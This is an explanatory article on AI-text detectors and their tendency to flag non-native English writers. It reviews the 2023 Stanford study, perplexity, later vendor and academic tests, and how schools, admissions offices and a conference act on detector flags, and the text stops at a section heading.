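# AI tools that disadvantage non-native English writers

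## How AI-text detectors work and what the 2023 Stanford study found

Some AI tools judge or serve people worse when they write English as a second language or use a variety of English other than the standard taught in schools. The question comes up with chatbots, automatic essay scorers and hiring software, but the best-known case is the AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Detectors spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, largely because teachers wanted to catch machine-written homework. Within a few months, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues at Stanford University reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) that they had run seven detectors on 91 essays by learners of English. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the essays AI-written.

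That 61% is a false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly labels as AI-written. A detector can have a very low false positive rate and still miss most machine-written text, and a detector that catches every machine-written essay may do so by flagging many human-written ones too.

### From a score to a label

A detector takes in a text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, that stands for the probability that AI wrote it. The tool labels texts that score above a threshold as AI-written and the rest as human. Couch's *Prediction Data from GPT Detectors* documents the scores from the Stanford study and gives the threshold as 0.5. It also describes the labels as uncalibrated, meaning that a score of 0.8 does not imply that AI wrote 80% of the texts with that score.

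Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Silge (2023), in *Classification metrics for #TidyTuesday GPT detectors*, lists a few individual scores from the same data. The detector Crossplag gave one essay by a non-native writer 0.828, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag it as machine-written and a threshold of 0.9 would not. But the higher threshold would also pass every machine-written text scoring between 0.5 and 0.9 as human. Some errors remain at any threshold. The detector Sapling gave a different non-native writer's essay a score that rounds to 1.00, while ZeroGPT gave 0 to an essay that the language model GPT-3 had written.

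Many current detectors give a verdict on the whole document and show the score less prominently. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors, notes that two of them sometimes return "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI. A teacher who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether the score was close to the threshold or far from it.

Detectors work in two main ways. A zero-shot detector runs the text through an existing language model and computes a score from the probability the model assigns to each word, without being trained on examples of human and machine writing. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of both. OpenAI built one in 2019 by further training RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, to distinguish the output of GPT-2, then OpenAI's largest released model, from the web text GPT-2 was trained on. The classifier recognised GPT-2 text about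 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too low for the tool to be used without human judgement.

Unlike a zero-shot detector, a trained classifier need not compute word probabilities. It can still penalise predictable wording if such wording separated the machine examples from the human ones in its training data. Popular accounts of the Stanford study tend to describe all detectors as if they were zero-shot.

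### Perplexity

The usual measure of predictable wording is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, given the words so far. (Strictly, it works on word fragments, but whole words make the arithmetic easier to follow.) For a text of N words,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A detector calculates perplexity by taking the logarithm of the probability of each word the writer used, averaging the logarithms, flipping the sign and undoing the logarithm. A perplexity of 3 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of picks from three equally likely words.

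Suppose a model gives the four words of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms average −1.04, and exp(1.04) is about 2.8. If the words are less predictable, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05, the logarithms average −2.88, and exp(2.88) is about 17.8.

One unusual word changes the perplexity of such a short phrase a lot. Replacing the first word of the plain phrase with one that has a probability of 0.02 raises the perplexity from 2.8 to 6.3. In a 300-word essay, the same swap would raise it by about 1%, so an essay's perplexity depends mostly on the writer's word choices throughout.

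This puts second-language writers at a disadvantage. Someone who knows a few thousand English words will mostly use the common ones, which tend to have high probabilities. Memorized phrases are also predictable. After "on the other", the word "hand" is almost certain, and a student who has prepared for a language test has many such phrases ready. The Guardian's *Programs to detect AI discriminate against non-native English speakers, shows study* (2023) says, roughly, that common words in a familiar pattern look like chatbot output because developers train chatbots to produce low-perplexity text.

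Mistakes such as wrong prepositions and misspellings, however, raise perplexity because they are improbable. Whether non-native writing scores lower overall therefore cannot be determined from the definition of perplexity alone and has to be measured.

### Seven detectors and 91 essays

In March 2023 the Stanford team tested seven detectors: Originality.AI, Quill.org's checker, Sapling, OpenAI's detector, Crossplag, GPTZero and ZeroGPT. The non-native texts were 91 essays for the TOEFL (Test of English as a Foreign Language), which universities use to assess applicants. They came from a Chinese education forum, and The Hechinger Report describes them as practice essays that students had uploaded voluntarily. All date from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT cannot have written them. For comparison, the team used 88 essays by US eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) from a public dataset that the Hewlett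 Foundation had assembled for an automated essay-scoring competition.

The seven detectors each judged 91 TOEFL essays, giving 637 verdicts. Silge's count of the public data shows that 390 of these were "AI", which matches the preprint's false positive rate of 61.22%. (The journal version has 61.3%, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023).) For the US essays, the average false positive rate was 5.19%, which works out to 32 wrong verdicts in 616.

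All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. If the detectors had made errors independently at those average rates, only about three essays would have received all seven flags. The higher number suggests that the detectors were reacting to the same property of the text, so a second detector is a poor check on the first.

Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 (97.8%) were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors. Cell Press's press release, *GPT detectors can be biased against non-native English writers*, misreported this as a single detector flagging nearly 98% of the essays, and The Guardian repeated the error. Individual detectors flagged between 48% and 76% of the TOEFL essays and between 0% and 12% of the native speakers' essays, according to rates that the blog AI Weirdness read off the study's bar chart.

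The detector listed as "OpenAI" is the GPT-2 Output Detector, the 2019 classifier described above, which was trained on the output of a model several generations older than ChatGPT. The web address in the Stanford team's methods section leads to it, and the software directory SimilarLabs lists it at the same address. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) records that the company launched a different classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it that July, citing its low accuracy. The GPT-2 detector's documentation, by staff at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, strongly advises against using it on ChatGPT text to make grave allegations of academic misconduct. Its false positives are real, but they are weak evidence of what OpenAI could build in 2023.

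An early draft of the paper, from April 2023, used 70 US college admission essays in place of the eighth-graders' work, most of them from an advice site's collection of successful examples. Such essays have usually been revised many times, so the gap might have shown only that detectors classify polished prose as human. Liang and colleagues then switched to the eighth-graders' essays, and the gap remained. The two groups still differed in age, in the questions they answered and in their purpose for writing, and the non-native group came from a single forum in a single country. Couch adds that the label "native" is coarse, since some writers in the US sets may have another first language. That flaw would more likely shrink the measured gap than create it.

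The sample of 91 essays is large enough to support the basic finding. The rate for any one detector has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, well below the 56-point gap. But a sample this small from one forum cannot establish a rate for non-native writers in general, so it is a mistake to quote the result as "61% of non-native writing."

### Word choice as the cause

The team's explanation for the gap between the two groups was that non-native writers use a narrower range of words and constructions, which lowers perplexity, and that the detectors penalise low perplexity. The gap alone does not establish this cause, but four pieces of evidence are relevant to it.

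Among the 91 TOEFL essays, the 18 that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the other 73, a difference far too large to put down to chance (P < 0.0001). Since all 91 essays came from the same forum, differences between Chinese and American students cannot explain this. This is still only a correlation, since weaker students may write more predictably and also differ in other ways that the detectors pick up.

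The researchers then gave each TOEFL essay to ChatGPT with the instruction "Enhance the word choices to sound more like that of a native speaker." The average false positive rate fell from 61.22% to 11.77%, perplexity rose, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven tools. About one verdict in nine was still "AI", contrary to press reports that every reworded essay passed as human. The topic and argument were meant to stay the same, so the change in verdicts must come from the change in language. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of vocabulary, because ChatGPT may well have also corrected grammar and smoothed sentences.

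The reverse experiment started from the US essays. ChatGPT rewrote them with the instruction "Simplify word choices as if written by a non-native speaker", which lowered their perplexity and raised the rate of AI labels from 5.19% to 56.65%, almost the level of the original TOEFL essays. An obvious weakness of this result alone is that ChatGPT had rewritten the essays, so labelling them AI-written was arguably correct. But when ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with the opposite instruction, the rate of AI labels fell, so machine involvement alone cannot explain both results. The two experiments together make a much stronger case than either one, although a version with human editors would have been cleaner still.

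Finally, the team looked beyond language learners by measuring the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Its submission and author-response periods ended before ChatGPT came out. Abstracts by authors in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than those by authors in English-speaking countries (P = 0.035). The difference held when the team adjusted for reviewers' ratings (P = 0.033), so weaker papers alone do not explain it.

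This is the weakest of the four results. Country is a rough proxy for first language, because many researchers in the field at American universities grew up elsewhere. The paper reports the significance of the difference but not its size. The test was also one-sided, and a two-sided test would roughly double the P-value to 0.07, above the customary 0.05 threshold. The comparison supports the first step of the argument, that non-native writing tends to be more predictable even among professionals. But the team did not run any detector on the abstracts, so it is unknown whether one would have flagged any of them.

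The study also did not establish that the detectors measure perplexity. The team computed it themselves, with the largest GPT-2 model, and did not examine the inner workings of the seven products. In *AI-Detectors Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, senior author James Zou said that detectors typically score text on perplexity. That cannot be literally true of the GPT-2 Output Detector, which is a trained classifier. The evidence better fits the looser claim that plain, predictable wording led these tools to label text as AI-generated, whether or not they computed perplexity.

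### The case against using detectors to evaluate people

Based on these results, the team strongly cautioned against using detectors in evaluative or educational settings, especially on the work of non-native writers. Zou's advice in the press release was to "try to avoid using these detectors as much as possible".

A school might accept a few detector errors if they fell on all students equally, but these fell on a predictable group because of how its members write. A student whom the tool flags once is therefore likely to be flagged again on the next essay. Developers train language models to produce probable words, and a person with a limited vocabulary also produces probable words, so a detector that relies on predictability has little basis for telling the two apart. Raising the threshold helps only writers whose scores are near it, and Silge's analysis suggests that many non-native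 writers' scores were not. The average log loss, a penalty that grows steeply as a wrong score approaches certainty, was 3.60 for non-native writers' texts and 0.12 for native writers' texts.

Rewording also made AI-written text harder to detect. Together, the two findings seem to create perverse incentives. A student who cheats with a little care can avoid detection, while an honest student who writes plain English may be flagged. The honest student's most reliable remedy is to run the essay through ChatGPT, which the detector is meant to discourage. Liang and colleagues noticed this paradox themselves, and it is perhaps the most persuasive part of their case because it does not depend on the exact size of the 61% figure.

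The Stanford researchers recommended that developers move away from plain perplexity. Alternatives included watermarking, in which a language model leaves a hidden statistical trace in its output, and the approach of DetectGPT, a zero-shot method that checks how a text's probability changes under small alterations. The researchers did not test DetectGPT because it needed orders of magnitude more computation and few people were using it at scale.

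"GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers" describes its research as a pilot study with relatively small samples. The paper reports that most of the detectors used GPT-2 as their underlying model, and that a tool built on a newer model might behave differently. The study covered perplexity-based detectors and trained classifiers, which were the common types in early 2023, and did not claim to represent every technique.

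Those admissions are hard to reconcile with the stronger language in the journal version, which Times Higher Education quotes as saying that detectors "inherently discriminate" against non-native writers. Tests of seven products on one date in March 2023 can show that tools then on the market, some of them already in use on students, failed badly on one group of writers, but not that the failure is inherent in detection. The rewording experiments make the reason for the failure fairly clear. Weixin Liang, the lead author, has not softened the conclusion since. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang's 2026 doctoral dissertation, repeats the 2023 figures, calls the detection of individual texts "unreliable and potentially biased", and turns to estimating the share of AI text in large collections, which does not involve accusing any individual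 writer. GPTZero has since updated its detector and reports that version 5.0 flags none of the 91 TOEFL essays.

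## Whether newer detectors still misjudge non-native writers

The 2023 study by Liang and colleagues tested seven tools in a single month. Companies that sell detectors reply that the test was poor and its result does not apply to their products. Turnitin, best known for its plagiarism checker, objects that the study used only 91 practice essays, which it says were all shorter than 150 words. Turnitin's detector was not among the seven, and it does not assess texts under 300 words.

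Length matters because a short text gives a detector less to analyze. Turnitin tested its detector on 800,000 academic texts written before ChatGPT and found more false positives among those under 300 words. It then set a 300-word minimum. If the US eighth-graders in the 2023 study wrote longer essays than the TOEFL candidates, length could explain part of the gap in their false positive rates. But the rate for the TOEFL essays fell from 61% to 12% after ChatGPT reworded them, which length could explain only if the rewording also made them much longer.

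The comparison group is a more serious weakness. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) point out in *Style as a Confound* that comparing two populations mixes the effect of language proficiency with differences in topic and writing style. In *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, Emi (2025), writing for the detector company Pangram, objects that the Stanford team counted essays as human even after an AI model had modified them. The objection is fair for the rewording results but doesn't apply to the 61%, which comes from the original essays.

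### Training detectors on learners' writing

Defenders also argue that a detector stops penalising learners once its training data include enough of their writing. The best evidence for this comes from ETS, the organisation that runs the TOEFL and the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, by Jiang and three colleagues there (2024), describes classifiers trained to tell ChatGPT's GRE essays from those of real candidates. The classifiers were almost 100% accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. According to Emi, the study used about 2,000 essays by non-native speakers.

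Perplexity was one of the features the classifiers used, so using it does not by itself produce the gap. A classifier trained on many plain essays labelled "human" can learn to give predictable wording less weight, or to use other signs alongside it.

But ETS was testing its own detectors under conditions that few teachers have. It knew the essay questions in advance and had many genuine answers to train on. Emi calls the setting "highly simplified and contrived" and notes that the team did not test the commercial products that schools use. Hao (2026), one of Jiang's co-authors, concludes in the chapter *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that carefully developed detectors are not necessarily biased, but warns that error rates may still differ for second-language writers.

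### Turnitin's and Pangram's own tests

Turnitin tested its own detector on public collections of native and learner English, using up to 2,000 texts per group in each of two length bands. Among texts of at least 300 words, the detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of those by non-native writers and 1.3% of those by native writers, according to the figures Emi quotes. Turnitin reports that this difference is not statistically significant. Among texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was wider, and the rate of false flags exceeded the company's 1% target.

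The claim of no bias therefore holds only for longer texts, and even for those the test could have missed a modest gap. With 2,000 texts in each group, the results are compatible with a non-native rate about 0.8 percentage points above the native one. Turnitin also had trouble matching the two groups, because it found no comparable public collection of full-length university work by both.

Pangram's figures are much lower. Emi reports that its detector wrongly flagged eight of 25,021 learner texts (0.032%) from four public datasets that Pangram had kept out of its training data. Emi describes this rate as not significantly higher than Pangram's general false positive rate of 0.01%, but that looks doubtful. At exactly 0.01%, one would expect two or three false flags in a set that size, and eight or more would occur by chance in fewer than one test in 200. Pangram may well wrongly flag learners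 more often than other people. Even so, at the reported rate, a teacher would see about one false flag in every 3,000 learner texts.

Emi also reports that Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays from the Stanford study. This sounds more impressive than it is. If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of such essays, its chance of flagging none of the 91 is

$$(1-p)^{91}$$

A detector that wrongly flags 3% of these writers would still get a perfect score on this test about one time in sixteen. A perfect score therefore rules out error rates above roughly 3.2% at the usual 95% confidence level, but it can't rule out lower ones. The essays have also been public since 2023, so any company can check its product against them before release.

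### Independent tests of commercial detectors

Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested Pangram, Originality.AI, GPTZero and an open-source RoBERTa-based detector on 1,992 passages, including news stories, restaurant reviews and résumés. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from the university's Becker Friedman Institute, reports that on medium and long passages Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. The RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged between 30% and 78% of human-written passages, depending on the scenario. The brief breaks down false positives by genre but not by the writer's first language.

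In a newer test, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018, well before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged one of them, and its true false positive rate on such abstracts is unlikely to exceed 0.11%. Many scientists who publish in PNAS presumably have a first language other than English, but this study also did not report results for them separately. The abstracts had also been through a journal's editorial process, unlike a student's homework.

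Because Pangram is cautious about flagging text, it also missed some AI writing. When language models rewrote 400 of the journal's abstracts, Pangram judged 6.5% of the GPT-5 rewrites to be fully human, and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. Still, a detector that hardly ever flags human writing is unlikely to treat one group of writers much worse than another. Pangram retired the tested version on September 30, 2026, and its successor needs separate testing.

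For non-native writers specifically, then, the reassuring figures for Turnitin and Pangram come from Turnitin and Pangram.

### Sixteen detectors on US school essays

In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) separated learners from other writers, though they tested publicly available detectors and not the main commercial ones. The team, from the security company Pindrop, ran 16 detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. English-language learners (ELLs), the US school term for pupils still learning English, wrote 10,664 of the essays. Because all the students attended US schools and wrote the same kind of essay, the groups are much better matched than those in the 2023 study. They presented the paper in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main conference.

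The team set each detector's threshold near the point where the share of human texts it wrongly flags equals the share of machine texts it misses. This makes the 16 detectors comparable, but a school would want a far more cautious setting. The benchmark results imply that at these thresholds Ghostbuster wrongly flagged about a third of human texts, and Desklib, the most accurate of the 16, about 2%. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false flags in both groups and might well narrow the gap between them.

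ELL students may also differ from their classmates in family income or in how much they write. To separate these influences, Stowe and colleagues used logistic regression, a statistical method, to predict a detector's errors from six factors at once: gender, race, economic disadvantage, ELL status, essay length and perplexity. The result for ELL status therefore compares essays that are alike on the other five factors. Because even a trivial effect can be statistically significant with so many essays, the team also calculated how much each factor contributed to the prediction and treated anything above 5% as meaningful.

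Because the regression controls for perplexity, it may understate how much worse ELL students fare in practice. If detectors flag learners because their wording is predictable, comparing only essays with equal perplexity removes the effect being studied. The raw difference in scores is therefore useful too.

Twelve of the 16 detectors gave essays by English-language learners (ELL) higher average scores than other essays, nine of them by less than 0.05. Four showed an effect of ELL status that was both statistically significant and above the 5% mark. The table lists those four below the three most accurate detectors. It gives accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random machine-written text above a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

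| Detector | AUROC | Extra score for ELL essays | Contribution of ELL status to predicting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 0.994 | 0.001 | 0.04% |
| Glimpse | 0.948 | 0.047 | 0.86% |
| Binoculars | 0.907 | 0.010 | 0.53% |
| BiScope (Essay version) | 0.805 | 0.016 | 5.25% |
| Ghostbuster | 0.667 | 0.143 | 6.50% |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE version) | 0.477 | 0.180 | 79.12% |
| Zippy | 0.262 | 0.135 | 14.84% |

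DeTeCtive's MAGE version and Zippy did worse than chance on these essays, so a school would have no reason to use them. The regression tended to predict errors less well for the more accurate detectors (a correlation of −0.49). This supports the companies' view that better detectors are also fairer, but not conclusively. A correlation of that size among 16 detectors falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and several of the 16 are versions of the same system. The regression also uses length and perplexity, so its success at predicting errors is only a rough measure of bias against any group.

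Stowe and colleagues divided the students into smaller groups and found that seven detectors flagged non-White ELL essays significantly more often than the rest, while only one did so for White ELL essays. This difference may reflect sample size rather than race, because there were 9,443 non-White ELL essays and only 1,221 White ones. Chance affects a small group's average more, so the White group as a whole would need a gap about two and a half times as large to pass the same significance test. Some detectors may therefore be equally biased against both groups but produce a significant result only for the larger one. A direct test of whether the two gaps differ would give better evidence than a count of significant results.

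### Two other datasets

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), which tested four open detectors on several collections of human writing, also found a gap for ELL students. All four detectors recognised ELL essays as human less often than other students' essays. The team works at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which offers its own detector. Desklib recognised 77% of ELL essays and 85% of the others as human, although Stowe and colleagues had found almost no gap for Desklib on an overlapping set of school essays. The two results most likely differ because of the threshold, since Basu and colleagues kept each detector's default setting. If so, the same detector can look fair or unfair depending on the threshold the user sets.

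Desklib did far worse on short, informal texts. It recognised only 26% of messages in Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) and 20% of texts in African American English as human. But the figure was only 35% for short texts in standard American English, so length and informality probably explain more of the drop than dialect does.

Most of the detectors tested in *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) were more accurate on non-native writers than on native ones, which at first sight suggests the opposite bias. Binoculars, for example, was about 95% accurate for people who had learned English as a foreign language and 90% for native speakers. The study used essays by 2,569 people from ICNALE, a collection of writing by Asian learners of English with some native speakers for comparison. English proficiency affected the accuracy of every detector tested.

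This does not mean that learners were less likely to be falsely flagged. Li and Wan had 12 language models write essays imitating each type of writer, and their accuracy figures combine these with the human essays. Because 92% of the texts are machine-written, accuracy mostly reflects how well a detector catches AI imitations of learners. Only 73 of the human writers were native speakers, too few for a firm comparison.

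### The same manuscript before and after editing

Park and colleagues compared original and edited versions of the same documents rather than comparing groups of people. They obtained 135,389 documents, mostly academic papers and application essays, that non-native writers had sent to Wordvice, an English-editing company, between 2018 and 2025. They paired each original with the version that a native-speaking editor had returned. The author and content are the same within each pair, so a change in a detector's score should come from the editing.

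The team ran 13 detectors on the documents. On originals from 2018 to 2022, which predate the wide use of chatbots, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for log-rank, a simple method based on how high each word ranks among a language model's guesses. These extremes reflect the set-up as much as the detectors, because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied a threshold of 0.5 throughout. Log-rank averaged 0.98 on the human originals and flagged all of them, but a different conversion would have given a different rate. The paper's tables also disagree in places. The false positive rate for MAGE, a trained classifier, in this period is 16.7% in one table and 21.9% in another.

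Across the whole collection, MAGE flagged 19.2% of the originals but 8.5% of the edited versions, while Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector, flagged 24.9% of the originals and 29.5% of the edited versions. These changes tended to be larger with heavier editing. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth. For individual documents, however, the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's response.

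These results fit poorly with the simple perplexity explanation, which says that non-native English is predictable and that a native speaker's edits should make it less so. One of the 13 detectors, log-likelihood, scores a text by its average log probability, which is also used to calculate perplexity. Its AI scores for the 2018–2022 documents rose slightly after editing, which means the editors had made the text more predictable, probably by correcting mistakes, which raise perplexity. ChatGPT's edits raised perplexity in the Stanford experiment, but it had been told to enrich the vocabulary of language-test essays, a different task from correcting a research paper. Non-native writing can therefore be more predictable than native writing in one setting and less predictable in another, and detectors do not all respond to predictability in the same way.

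Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native writers for comparison, so they could not test whether any of the 13 detectors flags non-native authors more often than native ones. They also included no machine-written texts, so the study does not show how much AI writing Binoculars would have caught at the setting where it flagged almost nobody. One of the three authors works at Wordvice, which supplied the documents and sells the kind of editing the study examined.

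## What a flag means and costs in education and publishing

A teacher or editor deciding whether to act on a flag first needs to know how often flags are wrong. Published false positive rates for non-native writers include 61% (the average in the 2023 Stanford study), 1.4% (Turnitin's test of its own detector on longer texts) and 0.03% (Pangram's test of its own detector).

Suppose 1,000 non-native writers each submit an essay. AI wrote 200 of the essays, and the detector catches 90% of those, or 180. It also flags some of the 800 that people wrote.

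| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 180 | 488 | 73% |
| 1.4% | 180 | about 11 | 6% |
| 0.03% | 180 | fewer than 1 | about 0.1% |

At a false positive rate of 61%, a flag is almost worthless as evidence that AI wrote an essay, because AI wrote 27% of the flagged essays compared with 20% of all the essays. At a false positive rate of 1.4%, about 94% of flags are correct.

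A flag is also weaker evidence when fewer writers used AI. If AI had written only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the detector with the 1.4% false-positive rate would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag about 14 others, so more than four in ten flags would be wrong.

A low false-positive rate also produces many false flags when a university checks every paper. Vanderbilt University applied Turnitin's advertised 1% rate to the 75,000 papers it had run through the company's software in a year, and estimated about 750 false accusations (Do, 2026, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*). This estimate is slightly high because it treats all 75,000 papers as human-written. Vanderbilt switched the detector off in 2023.

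Each student also submits many pieces of work. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, an honest student who submits 30 pieces has a 26% chance of at least one false flag, since 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26. Ardito (2023) does the same calculation for 70 pieces in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* and gets 50.5%.

A detector's errors on one student's essays are not really independent, however, because a person's style carries over from essay to essay. In the extreme case, a detector would flag every essay by 1% of honest students and none by the rest. Far fewer students would be falsely flagged than if the errors were independent, but those students would be flagged every time, and a committee could easily mistake the repetition for a habit of cheating.

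Ardito, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, objects to acting on flags even when the error rate is low, because nobody can check them. A plagiarism report links to the copied source, whereas a detector gives only an estimate. Hao, whose employer ETS builds detectors for its tests, replies that we respond to car accidents with regulation, not a ban. The comparison is partly fair, but schools get most of the benefit from detectors, while the detectors' errors harm honest students.

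### AI-polished text

When an accurate detector flags a text, a language model usually did produce the wording, and the dispute is then about whether the writer did anything wrong. Ardito imagines two students. Alice writes an essay herself and accepts many of a chatbot's suggestions, while Bob has the chatbot write the whole essay and then changes a few words and sentences. Alice may well get the higher AI score, because the final wording of her essay came straight from the model. Ardito considers this a failure of the detector. But GPTZero classifies human-written text that AI has rewritten as "AI written", so by its definition the flag on Alice's essay is correct.

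Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, measured how often detectors flag text revised by AI. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash revise 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Pangram flagged 64% of the revised abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–2015.

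The lower figure in each pair is more reliable. Some writers had probably already used AI on the recent abstracts, since Pangram flagged 15% of the recent originals and GPTZero flagged 9%. Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 made little difference, reducing the share of revised recent abstracts it flagged from 85% to 80%.

Karr and colleagues describe these edits as a stand-in for permitted AI help, but their prompt was not limited to grammar. It asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, with at least some changes. A school that allows grammar correction might well forbid that. The team also found that software sold to disguise AI text defeated both detectors almost completely, so a student who openly polishes their writing with AI may be more likely to be flagged than one who sets out to deceive.

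NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, tested narrower edits before screening papers for its position-paper track, which publishes argumentative essays about the field. The track's chairs had GPT-5.5 proofread and lightly copy-edit ten 100-word passages from papers that predate ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged none of the edited passages. This is thin evidence, because zero out of ten is compatible with a true flag rate as high as 26%. The chairs also used a stricter threshold than Karr and colleagues did. Still, the two results together suggest that Pangram flags text that AI has rewritten but not text that it has only corrected.

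This matters for non-native writers because they differ in how much help they need. A fluent writer may want only a few prepositions fixed, while someone who thinks or drafts in another language may need a chatbot to rewrite whole sentences. The result can look like machine writing even if every idea is the author's. Karr and colleagues did not test multilingual writers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

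### AI use in admissions essays

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much more non-native writers use AI. The researchers ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant submitted five essays and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited writing or translation help. From 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI.

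ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so essays from the first three years served as a check on the detector. GPTZero flagged almost none of them as AI-written, and Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. The test is valuable because it used essays with real stakes and came from outside the detector companies, although GPTZero gave the team free access. But people who apply to a competitive American master's programme probably write better English than many learners.

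In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Language is probably only part of the reason, because the gap between applicants who submitted language-test scores and those who did not was smaller than this. The figures also do not distinguish essays written by AI from applicants' own essays that AI heavily rewrote, and they leave out lighter editing, which the programme also banned.

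AI improved the essays, especially their grammar, style and clarity, and it helped international applicants most. Yet applicants who used it were admitted less often. To estimate the penalty, the team compared applicants in the 2023 and 2024 cycles, adjusting for about 400 characteristics, such as grades, test scores and recommendation letters. Each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. The average AI user submitted 2.32 such essays, for a total penalty of about 3.5 points. When the team also adjusted for writing quality, the penalty rose to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 in total, because better prose had offset part of it. Applicants who used AI may differ from other applicants in ways the team could not measure, so these estimates are less certain than those of an experiment.

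The admissions office had not run the essays through any detector, so the penalty presumably came from readers' own suspicions. To test this, Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each and guess which ones AI had written. They guessed better than chance but much worse than commercial detectors. GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays the officers thought more likely to be AI-written. The officers also rated essays they suspected lower, even after the team adjusted for quality and for whether GPTZero had labelled the essay AI-written.

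An honest applicant whose essay sounds like a chatbot's may lose marks even if nobody runs a detector. That applicant never learns of the suspicion and has no decision to appeal. Turning off detection software does not solve this problem, and an accurate detector might even clear some people whom readers wrongly suspect.

### How institutions act on flags

Several other US universities moved away from automated detection around the time Vanderbilt did, according to Do. Ardito reports that British universities objected when Turnitin began showing an AI score on every assignment, and that the company added an option to hide it.

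Others argue that a flag should prompt a closer look but never settle a case. One of them, Do, who runs an education-technology company, also wants each institution to publish the false positive rate it assumes and to consider that rate alongside its number of submissions and share of international students. Hao recommends shared institutional rules, so that the consequences of a flag do not depend on which instructor sees it.

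A conversation is much better than an automatic penalty, but it still burdens honest writers. In the worked example, 11 of them would have to explain themselves even at the 1.4% rate. Ardito points out that misconduct investigations cause students severe anxiety. An international student may also have a visa at stake.

NeurIPS went much further in 2026. Its position-paper track required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. Pangram splits a paper into short passages, and its score is the share of passages that it judges AI-written. The chairs rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, normally without appeal:

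- 77 had scores of at least 90%.
- 79 had scores of at least 80% and an additional warning sign, such as an author with another rejected submission.
- 22 had scores of at least 50% and authors who had not declared any AI use.

Another 123 submissions scored between 80% and 90% without such a warning sign. Their authors had until June 15 to prove they had followed the rules.

With such high thresholds, probably few of the rejected papers were free of AI text. As a check, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on a related subject, and none reached 50%. But they did not break down their checks by authors' first language. The greater danger is probably to authors who wrote the argument themselves and relied on AI for the English. The chairs classed translation, heavy copy-editing and restructuring as "borderline permissible", but a high score does not distinguish these uses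 from having AI write the paper.

Do puts the burden of proof on the institution, while the NeurIPS chairs put it on authors, arguing that reviewers should not have to sort careful AI users from careless ones. The chairs' approach is a reasonable way to protect volunteer reviewers, and authors knew the rule before they submitted, but it is harder to justify for a student who faces expulsion. The stakes can be high in publishing too. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that some writers fear they could lose their reputations or jobs over a false flag.

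### The Yale and Minnesota cases

In two well-documented disputes at US universities, international students received severe penalties, and neither penalty rested on a detector alone.

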